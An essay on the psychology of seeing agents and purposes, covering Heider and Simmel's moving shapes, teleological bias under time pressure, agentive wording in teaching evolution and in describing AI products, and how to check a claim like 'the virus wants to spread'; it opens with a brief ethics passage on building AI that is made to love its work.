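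A company might build an AI with a mind like ours and make it love its work. The AI would never want to refuse an order, so its will would never be overridden, and the comparison with slavery would fail on that point. That wouldn't show that the company had done nothing wrong. If parents brought up a daughter to want nothing except to serve them, we would object to how she came by that wish, however happy she was. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about AIs that would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. They want an AI with a humanlike mind to be free to explore values other than the ones its makers gave it.

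## Checking one's own readiness to see agents

A person asking whether a gene, a colony or a robot has aims may feel that it does before applying any test. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1940s, and their experiments help show how far to trust the feeling.

### Moving shapes

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The others wrote about living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story, typically one in which two men fight over a woman.

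Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36 women, to treat the shapes as people and asked what each was like. All but one described the large triangle with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "domineering", including those who thought the other two had provoked it. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more, so the way the shapes moved influenced the story people saw.

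Heider and Simmel made their film by moving cardboard figures frame by frame to depict a fight, a chase and an escape, so the experiment doesn't show that people see aims in movement generally. It also doesn't show that anyone believed a triangle had a temper. One student seemed to be joking, writing about "lovers in the two-dimensional world" and apologising for not having caught their exact conversation.

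The main result held up when Ratajska and colleagues made 32 new colour videos and showed them to 66 people. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* reports that these viewers again described the shapes in social terms without being told to. The videos lasted only 13 to 23 seconds, and *When shapes are more than shapes* notes that their plots went beyond conflict. The amount of social meaning people saw varied a lot between viewers and between videos.

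Recent studies have looked at what makes moving shapes seem more like agents. *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution* reports that viewers wearing virtual-reality headsets seemed to form stronger emotional connections with the shapes than viewers watching a screen. *Sound effects have only minor contribution to perceptions of anthropomorphism and animacy* (Collins, Murad and Manji, 2025) reports that sound added little. A stronger impression of an agent is not always more accurate, however. *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings but not detection* (Kawabe, 2025) reports that the position of a shape's eyes could make it seem more alive without making people any better at detecting that it was chasing something.

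It is unclear whether other apes share the tendency. *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes* (2026) reported that difference, but the virtual animals walked on legs while the shapes slid along rigidly, so the chimpanzees may have been responding to how the animals moved.

### Purposes under time pressure

Deborah Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset (2009) tested whether adults see purposes in nature when they have little time to think. They asked undergraduates to judge explanations as correct or incorrect, some at their own pace and others within a few seconds. The hurried students accepted more false purpose-based explanations, such as the claim that the sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life. They did not accept more false physical explanations, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

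In *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) repeated the test with about 80 chemists, geoscientists and physicists at leading American universities. The scientists accepted fewer false claims about purpose than undergraduates did, but they also accepted more when hurried. In a second study they did no better than humanities scholars, which suggests that long education reduces the tendency but training in physical science doesn't reduce it further.

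Most of the early participants lived in Western countries, so they might have learned the habit from religions with a creator. Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, therefore tested 105 students in Beijing, who reported very little belief in gods. The students had unlimited time in half of the conditions, as before, and 5.3 seconds per sentence in the other half. Time pressure raised mistaken acceptance of purposes by 14 per cent and errors on other sentences by 6 per cent. Overall, the Chinese students accepted fewer false purposes than Western students had in earlier studies. In a study of how children's thinking develops, Schachner, Kelemen and colleagues also found a bias in China towards explanations by function.

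The difference in Beijing was barely statistically significant, and part of it may be due to hurried students simply answering "true" more often. All the purpose sentences were false, while the other sentences were a mixture of true and false, so this habit would cause more extra mistakes on the purpose sentences. Kelemen and Rosset's comparison with false physical explanations guards against this problem better. Rottman and colleagues also mention successful replications in America and Ireland, and one unpublished failure.

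Davenport and Coley (2025) found the effect again in *Means to an end*, a study of 157 American students. Those who had to answer within two seconds accepted an average of 5.9 out of nine false purposes, while those who had to wait ten seconds still accepted 4.5, or half.

Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Kelemen thinks that people see nature as designed and have to suppress this intuition to answer correctly. One result from Beijing counts a little against the claim about suppression, because students who were better at suppressing automatic responses in another task did not reject more false purposes. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018) mention evidence that explanations by purpose may take less thought. Ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, quoted in MindBlog's *teleological reasoning about nature* (2013), suggest that such explanations express how living things depend on one another, not a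 belief that anyone designed them. On their view, a person who agrees that trees produce oxygen "so that animals can breathe" may mean only that animals need the oxygen.

### What a bias does to a claim

A tendency to see agents too readily makes a quick judgement less reliable, but it doesn't make the judgement false. In an invented example, a hurried observer sees aims in 90 of every 100 things that have them and in 60 of every 100 that don't. If half of the things she looks at have aims, 60 per cent of her reports of aims are right, which makes each report weak evidence but slightly better than a guess. If more time reduced her false alarms from 60 to 10 in every 100, 90 per cent of those reports would be right.

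No experiment has measured such figures for claims about genes or colonies. Researchers who test how people judge purpose-based explanations under time pressure decide beforehand, partly on the advice of scientists, which explanations are wrong. Their results can show that people accept "moss forms around rocks in order to stop soil erosion" too easily, but the reasons for thinking it false come from biology. So someone who rejects all talk of goals in bacteria can't cite these experiments as support, and someone who defends such talk can't cite the fact that nearly everyone sees a bacterium as heading for food.

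People who agree to a sentence within a few seconds also may not believe it. They may be agreeing to the nearest true thing it could mean, or may change their minds a moment later. And these sentences mostly mention purposes, not minds. Davenport and Coley expected students who had just practised explaining things by purpose to misjudge more often what characters in a story had intended. They found no such effect, and students who accepted more false explanations of this kind judged accidental harm no differently from other students.

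### Does the wording do harm?

Cristine Legare, Jonathan Lane and Margaret Evans (2013) tested whether agentive wording affects how children understand evolution. They gave 88 children, aged 5 to 12, stories about how animals had changed. Some stories said what the animals wanted, some said what they needed in order to survive, and some described natural selection accurately. The stories about wants were the least likely to lead to an accurate interpretation. The stories about needs worked about as well as those about natural selection, and the researchers suggested that talk of needs might help children towards the correct explanation.

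That last result is surprising, because many of older students' mistakes come from a belief in needs. Kelemen (2012) describes how students and adults still believe after instruction that organisms have their traits because those traits help them survive. This belief leaves out the ancestors that left more offspring because they had those traits. Talk of needs may help children if they then hear the rest of the explanation, but may otherwise mislead them. The study included only 88 children, spread over a wide range of ages, so it can't settle this.

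Young children can learn the full explanation of how natural selection changes a species. Kelemen and colleagues (2014) read five- to eight-year-olds a picture book about invented animals called pilosas, whose insect food had moved into narrow tunnels. Pilosas with thin trunks ate more and had more young, so thin trunks became common. Many of the children could then explain a change in a different animal, and still could three months later. The study didn't test a version in which the pilosas wanted thin trunks, so it doesn't show whether that wording would have done any harm.

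Evidence from university courses supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Jason Wingert and colleagues (2022) surveyed 83 students to compare a course that directly challenged explanations by purpose with one that didn't. Students in the first course came to accept fewer such explanations and understood natural selection better. However, the courses differed in content, and the researchers had not assigned students to them at random.

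Experiments have also tested whether metaphors outside biology influence readers. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) gave people a report on crime in an imaginary city. When it called crime a beast preying on the city, 74 per cent proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 56 per cent when it called crime a virus infecting the city. Very few said that the metaphor had influenced them. Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014) ran four further experiments, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in new experiments in 2015. They argued that public opinion about crime had changed since their first study and that the measure had to allow for this. An effect that depends so much on how it is measured is probably small. These experiments also tested only one word in one report, so they can't show how years of reading about selfish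 genes might affect someone.

Advertisers and journalists also describe machines as agents, and critics worry that this makes people trust them too much. Collins and colleagues list greater trust among the advantages of making a product seem human. But Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) found no overall increase in trust when they showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some with humanlike wording and some without. The effect seemed to vary with the product and the kind of wording. Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) varied how a simulated chatbot presented its answers to 2,165 people. Adding a voice made people rate its information as more accurate. Having it call itself "I" instead of "the system" raised those ratings in only one context. Both studies measured the trust people reported, and neither tested whether they followed bad advice.

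The evidence of harm is strongest for one specific claim, that telling children animals changed because they wanted to makes it harder for them to learn why the animals changed. This doesn't show that such language also harms biologists who already know the mechanism. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* allows that stories about agents may satisfy scientists too easily, but it recommends testing the stories, which scientists can do without giving them up.

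### Seeing too few agents

People can also fail to see agents that are there. The primatologist Frans de Waal called one form of this mistake "anthropodenial", the refusal to recognise humanlike traits in animals or animal-like traits in ourselves. Chimpanzees often kiss after a fight, and de Waal saw no reason to call this "mouth-to-mouth contact" rather than reconciliation. He argued that if closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are responsible. Otherwise, one has to suppose that evolution produced the same behaviour in two different ways.

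This argument weakens as the relationship becomes more distant. It is fairly strong for chimpanzees and much weaker for ants, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago. It does not support claims about genes or thermostats.

Levin and Dennett complain more broadly of "teleophobia", an exaggerated fear of attributing goals. Biologists learn this caution in their training. According to Bourrat and Barron, they see goals in an explanation as something like little people placed where they don't belong. The caution can discourage useful experiments. In 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disturbed the development of tadpoles so that parts of their faces formed in the wrong places. Many of the faces became largely normal anyway, because the parts moved by unusual routes to roughly where they should have been. A biologist who assumed that each part follows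 a fixed path would have had no reason to try this, but one who asked what end the process reaches would have. The result shows only that the tadpoles' development is plastic, not that the parts of their faces want anything.

In the mid-1980s Gordon Burghardt, who studies reptiles, proposed a middle course that he called critical anthropomorphism. The biologist imagines herself in the animal's place, but with its senses, needs and history instead of her own, and then tests the resulting idea. Hognose snakes, for example, roll over and lie still when threatened. A person playing dead would watch to see whether the danger had passed. Burghardt and Harry Greene (1988) found that newly hatched hognose snakes recovered more slowly when a person nearby stared at them than when the person looked away. The snakes were therefore sensitive to the threat while lying still, though it doesn't follow that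 they meant to deceive it.

The psychologist Clive Wynne regards even this version as unscientific. Burghardt answers that it is a way of finding hypotheses, not an explanation. That is also the defence of licensed anthropomorphizing about genes, but Burghardt's version has an additional justification. Snakes have eyes and a nervous system, so the hypothesis that a snake is watching may be literally true.

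### Checking a sentence about a virus

People quickly accept sentences like "The virus wants to spread." *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* (Roberts, Handley and Polito, 2024) begins with two explanations of why the coronavirus spread: people failed to keep their distance or wear masks, or the virus spread so that it could replicate and survive. The virus's later survival cannot have made anyone catch it earlier, although the second explanation makes it sound like a cause.

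The first check is to slow down and ask what sort of purpose the sentence claims. Davenport and Coley have some evidence that this helps. They gave some students a short text on where explanations by purpose are appropriate and where they aren't, followed by practice in giving such explanations. These students accepted fewer false purposes than the others, 4.7 out of nine compared with 5.6. Davenport and Coley had predicted that they would accept more, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on it. The reduction was also small, so thinking about purposes in general isn't enough.

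The next check is to restate the sentence without the agent and see which predictions are lost. A biologist would usually mean "variants of the virus that infect more people become more common." This restatement keeps the original's most useful prediction, that a variant which passes more easily between people will replace one that passes less easily.

The original sentence also suggests things that the restatement doesn't:

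- **Mutations will appear when the virus needs them.** A person who wanted to spread would look for a way round a vaccine. In the restatement, such a mutation has to occur by chance before it can become common.
- **The virus will avoid dead ends.** Poliovirus normally multiplies in the gut and spreads from there. Occasionally it gets into the spinal cord and paralyses the patient, which does nothing to help it reach anyone else. The biologists Bruce Levin and James Bull pointed out in 1994 that selection inside a patient can favour viruses that multiply well there, even if they never leave.
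- **The virus will become harmless to keep its hosts alive.** After people released the myxoma virus among Australian rabbits in 1950, its commonest strains did become less deadly, because rabbits that survived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus. But those strains still killed most of the rabbits they infected.

The first two predictions are false, and the third is true only when killing a host quickly reduces the number of new infections. Restating the sentence therefore loses no reliable predictions, and it makes clear what to measure.

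A last check, which guards against the opposite mistake, is whether the agentive version leads to anything worth investigating. Someone who imagines herself as a virus might think of infecting people before they feel ill, while they are still going to work. The coronavirus behind the 2020 pandemic often spreads this way. But the related virus that caused the SARS outbreak of 2003 spread mainly from people already ill, which made it much easier to stop by isolating patients. The same supposed desire to spread fits both viruses, so imagining it can lead someone to ask whether a virus spreads before symptoms appear, but can't show whether it does.

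Whether to call the virus an agent in public is harder to decide. Roberts and colleagues surveyed 289 adults in Britain and found that those more inclined to attribute purposes and human traits to things reported changing their behaviour more during the pandemic. They also felt less uncertain and less threatened, which the researchers thought might make people less likely to change their behaviour. The study measured beliefs at one time and did not vary the wording of any message, so it can't show that calling the virus an agent would change anyone's behaviour. A health official loses little by saying that variants which infect more people become more common, and her readers are then less likely to expect the virus to turn mild because it would be sensible for it to do so.
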